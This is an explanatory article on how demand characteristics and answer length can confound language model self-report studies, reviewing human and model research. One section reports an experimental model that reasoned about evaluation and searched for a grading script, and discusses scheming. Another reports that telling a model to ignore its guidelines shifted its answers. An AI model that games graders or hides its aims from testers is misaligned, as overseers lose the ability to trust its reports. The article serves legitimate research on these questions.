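# Demand Characteristics and Answer Length in Language Model Self-Report Studies

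## What a self-report study measures, and how a longer answer can mislead it

A large language model is a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people have long asked them about themselves. In a self-report study, researchers ask a model about its own states, traits or behaviour and treat the answers as data. Some want to know when models claim to have experiences. Others hope that a model's account of what it would do can replace tests that are expensive to run. Companies have begun to act on such answers too. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, notes that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, interviews each model it retires and records its preferences, and that self-report is the easiest evidence to collect about a model.

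Many of these studies vary the framing, the part of the prompt that the experimenter changes while the question stays the same. If the answers differ, the framing caused the difference, but possibly for reasons that have little to do with its content. The prompt may contain demand characteristics, cues that suggest which answer the experimenter expects (the psychologist Martin Orne made the term known through work on human volunteers). Or it may make answers longer regardless of what they say, an effect called prompt-induced expansion, and a longer answer contains more of almost anything a researcher might count.

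### The basic experiment

The simplest version needs one model, one question and two framings. The experimenter sends the question many times under each framing, scores every answer and compares the averages.

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, ran a fuller version on seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Every trial ended with the same question, which asked what, if anything, the direct subjective experience was "in the current state of this interaction". In the experimental condition, they first told the model to "focus on any focus itself" and to keep doing so. One control replaced this instruction with a task about the history of the Roman Empire, another replaced it with a request for ideas about consciousness, and a third used the question alone. They ran each model through each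 condition 50 times. Another model then marked each final answer 1 if it contained a clear report of subjective experience and 0 if it did not. GPT-4o scored 100% after the focusing instruction and 0% in all three controls.

The prompt is the text that goes into the model. A system prompt is an additional block of instructions, normally hidden from the user, that sets the tone and rules for the whole conversation. An experimenter can put a framing in either place. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The University of Virginia's *Terminology* page equates 100 tokens with roughly 75 words, so a 200-word answer is about 270 tokens.

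Researchers repeat the question because the output is partly random. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software samples one of them. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. Even at temperature zero, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*, identical inputs can produce different outputs. But fifty answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from fifty independent respondents. In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026), a study of answer length, five models answered the same 68 questions, and the researchers gave each question its own baseline in the analysis. Treating all 1,348 answers as independent would have led them to overstate their certainty.

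Training also affects what a model writes about itself. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, then train it on example dialogues and human preferences. In the common method that Šekrst describes, people pick the better of two candidate answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the model towards answers that this network scores highly. This process favours answers that people like, and nobody checks what the model writes about its internal states against those states.

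Finally, the judge is a language model that scores answers according to written instructions. Using one saves a lot of labour, but an answer's length can affect its scores, and the size of the effect depends on the quality being rated. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had three judge models and a panel of people rate answers on several qualities. The judge models' ratings of verbosity correlated with word count at r = .87 (1 is a perfect correlation), compared with .44 for the human ratings. The judge models' ratings of responsiveness barely varied with length.

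### Twice the words, twice the markers

Suppose an experimenter asks a model to describe its state while it sorts customer complaints. The neutral framing names the task in a sentence. The realistic framing names the company, quotes a few of the complaints and adds that the customers are waiting. The experimenter then counts markers, words or phrases that serve as signs of the thing under study, here "I feel" and "I notice". The numbers are invented:

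| | Neutral framing | Realistic framing |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 100 words | 200 words |
| Average marker count | 2 | 4 |
| Marker rate | 2 per 100 words | 2 per 100 words |

The marker count, the number of markers in an answer, has doubled, but the marker rate, the number per 100 words, is unchanged. The study has a finding about "I feel" only if the experimenter reports the row for the count.

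Cohen's d puts such a difference on a common scale by dividing the gap between two averages by the pooled standard deviation, which measures how widely single answers scatter around the average for their own framing. If the pooled standard deviation of marker counts is 2, then d = (4 − 2) / 2 = 1.0. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so the experimenter can truthfully report a large effect on marker count, even though d for marker rate is 0.

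Mondal, Sukrita and colleagues (2026), in *Effect Estimates, Effect Sizes, Confidence Intervals, and P-values*, warn that these thresholds depend on context. They easily mislead with language models, because one model's answers to the same question can be very similar. If the standard deviation were 0.5, the same two extra markers would give d = 4, even if the answers said nothing more about the model's state. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, therefore asks researchers to calibrate effect sizes where the answers vary little.

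Three explanations fit the invented numbers. The first is deeper engagement, in which the realistic framing gave the model a concrete situation to respond to, so it had more to report and the second hundred words are part of that report. The second is expansion, in which a fuller prompt drew a fuller reply and the markers appeared at their usual rate. In that case, a question about bicycle pumps in the same setting would also have drawn a longer answer. The third is compliance with a cue, in which the model took the prompt's emphasis on waiting customers as a sign that a reply with some feeling in it would be welcome, and produced one.

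The constant rate suggests that the framing did not make the prose denser in markers such as "I feel", but it doesn't establish that the model merely expanded its answers. The rate could stay constant because the model complied with the cue by writing more of the same, or because it engaged more deeply and used the extra hundred words to describe something the short answers left out. Researchers who study chatbot ratings face the same difficulty. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of a French site where people vote on chatbot answers, accounts for length separately from formatting, since an answer may be long because it is complete. Controlling for length can then remove real signal along with the bias.

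If the answer had contained 8 markers in 200 words, the rate would have doubled. Added length at the old rate could not explain that increase, but a cue still could, so the cause would remain uncertain.

Pikuliak (2024) clearly states the suspicion about cues in *On Using Self-Report Studies to Analyze Language Models*, a letter objecting to giving models polls and questionnaires written for people. Pikuliak argued that the answers may not predict behaviour in other settings, that nobody should assume a model can introspect, and that models are "even more susceptible than humans to demand characteristics". The letter contains no experiment on demand characteristics, and its re-analyses of three published papers mostly expose missing controls and baselines. In one of them, a dummy model that gave every option equal probability matched national survey answers about as well as the Claude model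 under study did (average similarity 0.664 against 0.659). The letter does not discuss answer length, which could hardly matter in those studies because the model chose an option or filled in a word. Length becomes a problem when researchers let models answer freely and count what is in the answer.

### Four claims in one sentence

"The framing had an effect" can mean any of these:

1. The text changed.
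2. Its content changed, even between answers of equal length.
3. The change does not come from cues about the wanted answer.
4. The report tracks an internal state of the model.

Each needs more evidence than the one before. Lin argues generally that more ambitious claims need more evidence, so a tool for sorting text needs far less validation than a statement about a model's psychology.

To show that the text changed, an experimenter needs enough samples and little else. The invented study could manage that in an afternoon.

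Showing that content changes when length is held equal requires a fairer comparison, and the invented study shows no such change on the only content measure in the table, markers per 100 words. Making lengths equal is also hard, because a request about length can itself change the content. Šekrst asked a small open model, OLMo 2, whether it was conscious and collected 25 answers, of which 23 were denials and 2 were assertions. When the question also demanded a single word and no hedging, the same model gave 15 denials and 9 assertions, although nothing in the added instruction favours yes over no. This result counts against treating length as separate from content, but 25 answers are few, and the true shift could be a good deal smaller or larger.

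Ruling out cues requires considering what a prompt suggests to its reader. Šekrst also told OLMo 2 to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, and assertions of consciousness rose to 19 in 25. That instruction strongly suggests that the guidelines are suppressing a yes. Berg and colleagues took more care. Their focusing instruction never mentions consciousness, and under the control that does mention it, six of the seven models reported experience in at most 2% of trials (Claude 4 Opus reached 22%). Mentioning consciousness therefore does not explain their result. But an instruction to attend to one's own attention may still suggest what kind of reply is expected, and a control about consciousness in general cannot rule that out.

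A genuine response effect is a difference that comes from the content of the framing and remains once the experimenter has controlled both length and cues. "Genuine" refers only to the cause of the difference in the text, and doesn't imply that the model has an experience or even that its answer is true.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a self-report as introspective only if it accurately describes an internal state and is causally linked to that state. Fluency doesn't show that a report meets these conditions. When they asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe how it had written it, its description included reading the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. The description was much more likely an imitation of the many human writers in its training data who describe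 how they work.

Denials can also come from training text. Šekrst counted the phrase "as an AI language model" and found it 0.28 times per billion tokens in a large general corpus, but roughly 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion in the dialogues that developers had selected for fine-tuning. If a model learned a denial in training, quoting that denial settles nothing about the model's states. Šekrst applies the same reasoning to affirmations.

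One indirect test compares what models report about themselves with what they do. Contreras put 300 questionnaire items to 25 models, 30 times each and always in a fresh conversation, and compared the results with human ratings of the same models' open-ended answers. The average correlation was .09. Models that described themselves as verbose did not reliably write more words (r = .12). In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, to predict their own rates of behaviour such as giving in to pushback. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions correlated with measured behaviour at +0.04. Showing them the exact test items raised this to +0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well, at +0.28. The predictions seem to reflect some knowledge of how AI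 assistants tend to behave, but little about the particular model making them.

A more direct test manipulates the state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the internal activity that goes with a concept, added it to a running Claude model, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The report had to be accurate and change when the state changed. It also had to depend on the state by an internal route, since a model can guess its condition by reading what it has just written. Lindsey had only indirect support for a further criterion, that the model represent the fact of being in the state before putting it into words. The best performers, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under favourable settings, and Lindsey calls the capacity "highly unreliable".

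That is some evidence that a report can track a state. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, found that reports failed to do so in three older open models. Ferrara added a pattern that earlier researchers had associated with pain, then asked the models what had changed. The largest, Qwen2.5-32B, named pain in none of 2,880 trials with an added pattern. But a simple classifier could tell pain from sadness in the models' internal activity with 98% to 100% accuracy, and the pattern also changed behaviour. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and switching on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials under the pain pattern and 16% to 29% under a sadness pattern. From the self-reports alone, a researcher would have concluded that the intervention did nothing. With a little extra training, the two smaller models learned to report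 the state correctly on every held-out task, so the information was available.

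## Demand characteristics in people and in language models

Martin Orne came to study demand characteristics through hypnosis. To test whether a hypnotist controls people more than an ordinary experimenter does, he needed a task so pointless that people in a normal waking state would refuse it, but he never found one. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes the attempts. His team gave volunteers some 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, took away their watches and told them to keep working. After five and a half hours the experimenter gave up. In another version, a card told the volunteers to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next. They usually kept going for several hours, and said afterwards that they had thought the task was an endurance test or something similar.

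These groups had three or four people each, and Orne called the work highly informal. It also shows obedience to explicit instructions, which differs from guessing what an experimenter hopes to prove. Orne connected the two through motive, arguing that volunteers mostly think science is worthwhile and want to be a "good subject" (many asked at the end whether they had ruined the experiment). So they treat the experiment as a problem, work out its purpose and behave in a way that supports it. Orne defined demand characteristics as "the totality of cues which convey an experimental hypothesis to the subject". The cues can come from campus rumours, the recruitment notice, the laboratory or the procedure itself. For example, a student who takes the same test before and after a treatment knows that somebody expects a change.

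The better evidence in the paper comes from an experiment that imitated a sensory deprivation study but left out the deprivation. Researchers had reported psychological effects in people cut off from sights and sounds, and Orne suspected that the release forms and the red "panic button" caused some of these effects. His team had volunteers sit for four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. One group had a panic button. The other group of ten had no button and were told they were controls. Of 14 measures, 13 differed between the groups in the direction Orne had predicted, and six passed a rather loose significance threshold of 10%. The sample was small, but the rooms were the same, so the difference presumably came from what people thought the experiment was about.

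Orne suspected that cues influence people most when they convey the experiment's purpose without being obvious, because people who see exactly what the experimenter wants may overcorrect to be honest.

### Awareness, motivation and strategy

"Demand effect" covers several things a person might be doing, which Corneille and Lush separate into three levels in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*.

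Participants' awareness and motivation both affect how they respond to demand characteristics. A participant may guess the experimenter's hypothesis correctly, guess it wrongly, or have no guess at all. Someone who has a guess may want to comply with it or work against it. A participant who tries to work against the hypothesis but has it backwards ends up supporting it.

The third level is the strategy for complying. Some people fake the answer. Others deliberately imagine the effect and so feel it, much as a reader feels sad about a character in a novel. In the last strategy, which Corneille and Lush call phenomenological control, people produce a real experience to fit their expectations without noticing that they are doing so. They cite an old experiment in which people judged whether samples of distilled water contained salt. About 30% later said they would testify at a murder trial that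 they had tasted salt.

Even in people, a demand effect doesn't imply a false report. The participant may describe the experience accurately while the experimenter is wrong about what caused it.

### How large the effect is in people

Researchers can measure demand by telling some participants the hypothesis outright. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, did this in reruns of five well-known political science designs, with more than 12,000 respondents. One design tested whether people prefer a news story from an outlet friendly to their own party. The quantity of interest was a difference between two differences:

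demand effect = (T₁ − C₁) − (T₀ − C₀)

T and C are the average answers in the treatment and control groups. The subscript is 1 for people who learned the hypothesis beforehand and 0 for those who did not. If respondents try to help, the treatment effect should be larger among those who know the hypothesis, but it was not. Mummolo and Peterson then offered a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, the bonus enlarged one treatment effect by 14 percentage points and another by a borderline 5. The bonus had no effect in the samples from a commercial survey company.

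One objection is that the respondents weren't paying attention. *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, attributes this objection to a researcher named Sood. Mummolo and Peterson partly agree, since many respondents could not pick the hypothesis out of a list minutes after reading it. But inattention can't fully explain the lack of demand effects. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) told some of their 2,254 participants the hypothesis. This significantly changed what people believed the study was about, yet they behaved no differently in a money-sharing game, a moral dilemma or a test of attitudes towards a group.

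Asking participants for a favour affects their behaviour more than telling them the hypothesis. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, compared the two in 11 economic tasks with about 19,000 participants. When they told participants they expected them to do more or less of something than usual, the response averaged about 0.13 standard deviations. When they worded the request as "You will do us a favor if you...", it averaged 0.6.

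Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, used the favour wording with 236 students, 756 Mechanical Turk workers and 732 people on Prolific, a site that recruits research participants. The average shift from the neutral condition was 0.15 standard deviations or less in every pool. They also tested how far a dishonest experimenter could change a result by pushing the treatment and control groups in opposite directions. In one task, matching people's donations raised the average amount a charity received from $8.92 to $17.54, and opposing requests only shrank that gap to $6.20. On a task where they expected no effect, however, opposing requests produced false positives in both online samples. Those participants were more responsive than the students, and the samples were large enough for small shifts to be statistically significant.

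*The good-subject effect* (2008) did find that participants who knew the hypothesis tended to confirm it, depending on their attitude to the experiment or experimenter. According to Corneille and Lush, none of them admitted afterwards to having known it, although the researchers had arranged for them to hear it at the start. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pools 252 effects from 52 studies and finds an average effect of g = 0.21 (g is close to Cohen's d). But the prediction interval, which estimates where the effect in a new study might fall, runs from −0.46 to 0.89, so demand could create, inflate, hide or reverse a finding.

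De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, conclude that the potential impact of these effects is limited and that good design normally deals with it. Their conclusion seems fair for economic experiments with a clear predicted direction and real money at stake, but it is less reassuring for a study that asks people how they feel, where they lose nothing by answering to please.

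### What carries over to a model

Orne's explanation depends on volunteers who care about science and about doing well, and nothing comparable has to be true of a language model. The argument that models can nevertheless show demand effects has four premises:

1. The prompt contains information about the answer that the experimenter expects.
2. The model's output depends on that information.
3. In the text that the model learned from, an answer that someone has signalled often follows the signal.
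4. Preference training, the stage that favours answers people like, can reward agreement.

If all four hold, the expected answer becomes more probable without any wish to please.

The first premise is rarely in doubt. Orne thought that no experiment with people could be free of cues, and the wording of any prompt can also act as a cue. The kinds of cues differ, though. A model doesn't see an experimenter, but its training data may include papers about similar experiments, which are roughly equivalent to the campus rumours that human subjects hear. Asking each question in a new conversation removes the before-and-after cue, which is present when one conversation contains several questions.

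Researchers can test the second premise by changing the cue while keeping the question the same. Salecha and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Display Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Big Five Personality Surveys*, varied how many questionnaire items a model saw at once. Twenty items in a row are easier to recognise as a personality test than a single item about enjoying parties. As the number rose, the models described themselves more flatteringly, including as more extraverted and less neurotic. GPT-4's scores moved by 1.20 human standard deviations and Llama 3's by 0.98, far more than people's scores moved in most of the studies above. These models are now old, so the effect sizes may not hold for current models, but their answers clearly depended on context.

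The reason is less clear. When a model answers twenty items in one conversation, its earlier answers stay in the context, and a few flattering ones could make later ones more flattering too. Salecha and colleagues shuffled the items, but shuffling would not remove that influence. Nothing in the questionnaire suggested that the experimenters hoped for an extraverted model, either. The result shows that cues to a test can change answers, but not that the model was answering to confirm a hypothesis.

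In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) varied whether a prompt drew attention to the testing context and whether it drew attention to gender, then measured gender bias in four task formats. Small changes in wording substantially altered the measured bias and sometimes reversed its direction. This supports the second premise but counts against a simple version of the conclusion, in which a more obvious test always brings a model closer to the answer the tester would like.

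The best evidence for the third premise comes from models without preference training. Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, put an invented user's biography and opinions before a question. Larger models tended to give the answer that fitted the user, even when they had been trained only to predict text. But in plenty of text, the answer hinted at does not follow. A lawyer's leading question, for example, often precedes a denial. Whether a hint raises or lowers the probability of the expected answer therefore depends on what kind of text the prompt resembles. A heavy hint could backfire for reasons unrelated to Orne's honest students.

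The fourth premise also has direct support. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed the human preference data that developers use in training and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. But training can also work against a cue, as when a model has learned to deny having experiences and the prompt hints at a yes. That may be why merely raising the topic of consciousness had so little effect in the study by Berg and colleagues.

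The first two premises are enough to confound an experiment, because a cue that moves the answer in any direction can be mistaken for an effect of the framing. The last two premises only make one direction more likely.

Of the three levels in the human analysis, awareness applies to language models only in a weak sense, in that the output must depend on the cue but the model need not represent the fact that it is in an experiment. Motivation does not apply. Strategy can't be determined from the answer alone, because the same words might come from imitation or from a change the cue caused in some internal state.

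Of the findings about people, the effect sizes apply least well to language models. Some of those effects may be small because people skim, whereas a model processes every word of a short prompt. An experimenter can also cheaply collect ten thousand answers from a model, and Winichakul and colleagues got false positives from minor shifts when samples were large. Standard deviations also aren't comparable between people and a model whose answers barely vary.

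Mummolo and Peterson's design has a further limitation for studies of model self-report. If a hint increases claims of feelings equally in the treatment and control groups, their formula gives a demand effect of zero. That is correct for a study of the difference between two framings, but it would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know how often the model claims feelings.

### Related biases

The term "demand characteristics" can easily expand to cover every way that context influences an answer. In *The effects of demand characteristics on research participant behaviours in non-laboratory settings*, McCambridge, de Bruin and Witton (2012) reviewed research outside the laboratory and said researchers should stop using the term without qualification. With language models, at least five related concepts need to be distinguished from demand characteristics. The examples that follow are invented.

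| Term | What moves the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demand characteristics | A cue to the answer the experimenter expects | The prompt mentions a study of distress in overworked AI systems, and the model reports distress |
| Sycophancy | The user's opinion or feelings | The user insists that 7 × 8 is 54, and the model agrees |
| Social desirability | A general standard of what is admirable | The model rates itself as calm and hard-working, whatever the experimenter predicted |
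| Evaluation awareness | Signs that the exchange is a test | The model remarks that the customer's name looks made up, then behaves more cautiously |
| Instruction following | An explicit request | The prompt asks for two sentences in the voice of a frustrated clerk, and the model writes them |
| Scale-response bias | The format of the answer options | The model agrees with "I am calm" and also with "I am tense" |

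Social desirability and demand are hard to separate because they often favor the same answer. Mummolo and Peterson note that the admirable answer may or may not be the one the researcher is looking for. An experimenter can therefore separate the two by choosing a hypothesis that predicts an unflattering answer. If a hint about the hypothesis then makes the model describe itself as lazy, social desirability can't be the reason.

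Salecha and colleagues also had to check for a scale-response bias, because a model that agrees with everything will look extraverted if most items describe extraverts. They reversed the wording so that agreement meant the opposite. The shift became smaller but did not disappear, so a tendency to agree can explain only part of it.

Evaluation awareness means recognising that a prompt is a test. It need not bias a model's answers, since the model could answer as it would have anyway. Demand also requires information about which answer the tester expects, and a model can recognise a test without having that information.

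Demand effects are hardest to distinguish from instruction following. "You will do us a favor if you take a higher action than normal" is a strong hint to a person, who can decline. To a chatbot trained to do what users ask, it is close to an order. A large response to that sentence would show that the model follows instructions, which is already well known, but would reveal little about how it responds to the faint cues in an ordinary framing. De Quidt and colleagues' weaker wording, which only states an expectation, transfers better to language models.

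### When training rewards guessing the grader

A 2026 argument extends Orne's idea from cues in a prompt to training itself. During pretraining, a model learns from a lot of text about AI evaluations and how developers score them. Developers then train it with reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores its attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Graders are imperfect, so an attempt that begins by working out what the grader rewards will sometimes outscore one that simply does the task. Training then strengthens the habit of working that out. This can happen without the model wanting a high score, just as Orne's cues can affect volunteers who aren't being deceitful.

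The main evidence comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. During reinforcement learning aimed only at capabilities, an experimental OpenAI model went from reasoning explicitly about evaluation in 2.0% of runs early in training to 20.6% late in training. In some runs it reasoned about which decision the scoring would reward, and in others it searched the computer for a grading script.

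The rival explanation is scheming, in which a model hides its aims and plays along with its testers to protect those aims. The search for a grading script fits either account. The accounts differ in what should happen when a model has good reason to think nobody is evaluating it. If evaluation cues trigger reasoning about graders, that reasoning should fade, while a schemer would still have its aims. The study can't settle this, because its scenarios all resembled evaluations. A more deflationary objection is that the model was merely responding to context, as it was trained to. To answer that, an experimenter would need to give the model tasks whose grading rule conflicts with their evident purpose and see which one it served.

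Length also affects the 20.6% figure, which is the share of runs with at least one such remark, because longer reasoning has more room for one. If each stretch of reasoning has a 2% chance of containing a remark about evaluation, a run ten stretches long has a probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, of containing at least one, with no change in the underlying tendency. Some of the vocabulary counts do correct for length. For instance, "overshadow" went from 0.00032 to 0.28 occurrences per 100 words of reasoning. That increase is real, but "overshadow" is a strange word to take as a sign of thinking about graders.

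Graded tasks are also very different from questions about feelings, which usually have no correct answer for a grader to check. The argument applies to self-report only if a habit that a model learns on coding problems or safety scenarios carries over to questions about its own state, and the evidence from this one model doesn't show whether it does.

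## Experiments in which wording moved a model's self-report

Experimenters can rule out answer length as the cause of a change in self-report by asking for a rating from 1 to 7, which stays one character long however the prompt is worded. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, collected such ratings from four models while they worked on an impossible task.

### A tool that promised relief

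The models were GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Each acted by calling tools, which are small programs described in the prompt. One tool submitted data for validation. It rejected every submission, naming a new fault each time, and nothing in the prompt revealed that it would never accept anything. With every call, the model had to give a short free-text label for its current state and rate how aversive that state was, from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

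In half of the 80 main runs, the model could also call a tool named reset_state. According to its description, the tool was recommended for a model that noticed "elevated processing strain or resistance", and it would return the system to a neutral state. Calling it only returned a message that the reset was complete.

Szeider calls the test semantic invariance. A report that tracks the model's situation should stay the same when only the meaning of the surrounding text changes. The ratings failed this test, falling by an average of 1.17 points between each use of the relief tool and the next call, over 283 uses. No model successfully submitted the data in these runs or in the 120 follow-up runs.

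Ratings might fall after a tool call for two other reasons. Any break from being rejected might lower the next rating. The models also chose when to call the tool, so they may have called it when their ratings were unusually high, in which case the next rating would probably have been lower anyway (regression to the mean). To exclude these explanations, Szeider gave the models in the other 40 runs a neutral tool, described as a system status check, which returned a message that all services were running normally. The follow-up runs also included two ablations to separate the effects of the relief tool's description and its reply. One made only the reply plainer, and the other made only the description plainer. The table gives the average change in rating from the tool call to the next call.

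| Model | Relief tool | Neutral tool | Relief description only | Relief reply only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 | −0.49 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 | −1.14 | −0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 | −1.65 | −1.61 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 | −1.59 | −0.63 |

Across the four models, the relief tool lowered ratings by 0.87 points more than the neutral tool did, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 1.27. (For GPT-5.1 alone, the extra drop could be chance. Its ratings were already low, at about 2, and had little room to fall.)

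Comparing the relief tool with the neutral one doesn't fully rule out regression to the mean. Only the relief tool is described as something to use under strain, so the models may have called the two tools at different moments. Comparing whole sessions avoids this problem, because the experimenter decides which tool a session contains. Ratings rose as rejections accumulated, and in all four models they rose less when the relief tool was available. This comparison is still doubtful for Grok, which used 32% of its calls on the relief tool and 10% on the neutral one, and so received fewer rejections in the relief sessions. But GPT-5.1 used the two tools about equally often. Its ratings rose by 0.47 points between the early and late parts of the session with the relief tool, and by 1.74 with the neutral one. This is probably the study's cleanest evidence, although it comes from ten runs with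 each tool.

The description alone lowered ratings by 1.29 points on average, about as much as the full treatment. Szeider concludes that the description is the main source of the effect. This conclusion fits Grok best. In Gemini, the reply alone lowered ratings just as much. The plainer texts weren't wholly neutral, since the plain description still offered "a fresh start" and the plain reply still announced a reset.

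One possible mechanism Szeider suggests is anchoring, in which words such as "baseline" lower the reported number. However, the tool's description is in the prompt from the first call, so its vocabulary can't by itself explain a drop when the tool is used. His other candidates are demand characteristics and what he calls coherence maintenance, in which a model that has just used a relief tool continues writing as though relief had followed. These would be different processes in a person, but they are hard to tell apart in a language model because in both cases the context makes a lower number the more probable continuation.

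A further condition tested whether the models were just following instructions. The system prompt told them to rate only whether submissions were succeeding, and to treat words like "strain" and "baseline" in the tool texts as cosmetic. Ratings still fell after the relief tool, by 1.12 points for Grok and 2.41 for Gemini. Gemini's simple average drop was 1.71, and the larger figure is partly due to how the statistical model weights the runs. Opus never called the tool under this instruction, and GPT-5.1 called it too rarely to judge. Obedience is therefore a poor explanation for the drops in Grok's and Gemini's ratings, since the most explicit instruction in the prompt told them to disregard the tool's wording.

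The free-text labels changed less than the digits. Positive labels such as "hopeful" went from 34.5% before the relief tool to 39.4% after it, and negative ones from 11.1% to 9.5%, which is well within chance. Sorting the labels into only three groups may have hidden smaller changes. Still, these results don't support the idea that suggestion affects numeric answers less than words.

The experiment's main lesson for the design of self-report studies is that fixing the answer's length does not remove demand. The rating dropped when the wording changed, and prompt-induced expansion can't explain the drop, since a one-digit rating can't grow longer. A fixed format may even make demand harder to notice, because a digit leaves no room for a remark such as "the tool reported a reset, but nothing has changed".

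The drop could also reflect a real change in the model. The description may have altered the model's internal processing, and the model may have reported that change accurately in its rating. Szeider compares this to a placebo. A patient who takes a sugar pill and reports less pain may really be in less pain because of how the doctor described the pill. Szeider's experiment can't distinguish this explanation from a false report. The rating is useless for judging how the task is going in either case, but the difference matters to a researcher studying the model's state, and settling it requires a measurement that doesn't depend on the model's answer.

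### Reading the state before and after the question

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) made such a measurement in eight open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They used probes, which are simple formulas that each turn a model's internal activity into a score for one concept.

As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. To build a probe for happiness, Martorell and Bianchi had the model answer the same set of neutral questions twice, once under instructions to sound sad and once under instructions to sound happy. They averaged the activations for each version and subtracted the sad average from the happy one. After some rescaling, this gave a list of weights, v, which records how each activation differs between happy and sad answers. For any new list of activations, h, the score is

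score = h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + h₃v₃ + …

A high score means the activity resembles the activity behind happy answers. The researchers built three more probes the same way, for interest, focus and impulsivity.

A probe could easily pick up something other than its label, so two checks tested for this. The first added the probe's direction to the model's activations, which is called steering, and a judge model compared answers steered in opposite directions. The judge picked the intended answer 63% to 97% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In the second, a model was told to respond in, for example, the happiest way possible, and its response was scored with that instruction deleted. The scores moved in the expected direction in all 32 combinations of model and concept, and significantly in 31. These checks show that the probes measure expressed affect quite well, but not that they measure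 a feeling separate from the tone of the text.

For the main experiment, each model held 100 conversations of ten turns with a simulated user. After every turn, Martorell and Bianchi made a copy of the conversation and asked in the copy, "could you rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9?" They then discarded the copy, so no rating question affected later turns. To avoid the noise of sampling, they took the probability that the model assigned to each digit and calculated the average:

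rating = 0 × p(0) + 1 × p(1) + … + 9 × p(9)

They compared the probe's reading just before the model answered the rating question with its reading at the same point in the original conversation, just before the model answered the user's real next message. The median shift was 3.1 standard deviations.

Martorell and Bianchi found that asking models about their feelings shifted the probe readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and that asking how long the model's last response had been shifted them by the same median. The emotional content of the first question therefore can't explain the size of the shift. The cause may be the abrupt switch from conversation to printing a bare number, which both questions require. The probes were derived from ordinary prose answers, and they may be inaccurate when a model is about to print a digit. The result does show that a model's activity when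 it gives a rating differs greatly from its activity in the conversation the rating is supposed to describe.

Before the question, the probe had a significant positive association with the rating in 13 of the 32 combinations, where it explained an average of 2.0% of the variance in ratings. After the question, there were 19 such combinations, and the average rose to 13.6%. Both percentages overstate the association across all 32 combinations because they leave out those without a clear one. Martorell and Bianchi point out a further weakness in the later figure. After the question, the probe reads the same computation that produces the digit, so it may partly detect the rating itself.

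Their steering test is better evidence that something internal affects the ratings. They left the conversation unchanged and steered the model along the probe for the concept it was rating. Ratings moved in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations. Steering in opposite directions produced ratings that differed on average by 0.9 to 2.1 points, depending on the concept. Szeider's placebo interpretation requires this kind of link, where changing internal activity changes the report.

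The reports must also be accurate, and the evidence for that is much weaker. A rating was most strongly associated with the probe for its own concept in only 9 of 32 combinations, when picking one of the four probes at random would give 8. (A finer comparison found slightly more specificity than chance.) Over the ten turns, ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose while the corresponding probe scores fell. A happiness rating from one of these models seems to depend on the model's internal activity but to provide little information about happiness in particular. Martorell and Bianchi's largest model had 27 billion parameters and is surely much smaller than the ones Szeider tested, so the result may not apply to those models. Within the range of sizes they studied, however, Martorell and Bianchi found that larger models were no better at reporting the specific state they were asked about.

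### Asking a model to attend to its own attention

Wording changed reports much more in Berg and colleagues' experiment with the focusing instruction. The models answered freely, and the table shows the percentage of 50 trials in which the judge model found a report of experience.

| Model | Question alone | Ideas about consciousness | Roman history | Focusing instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
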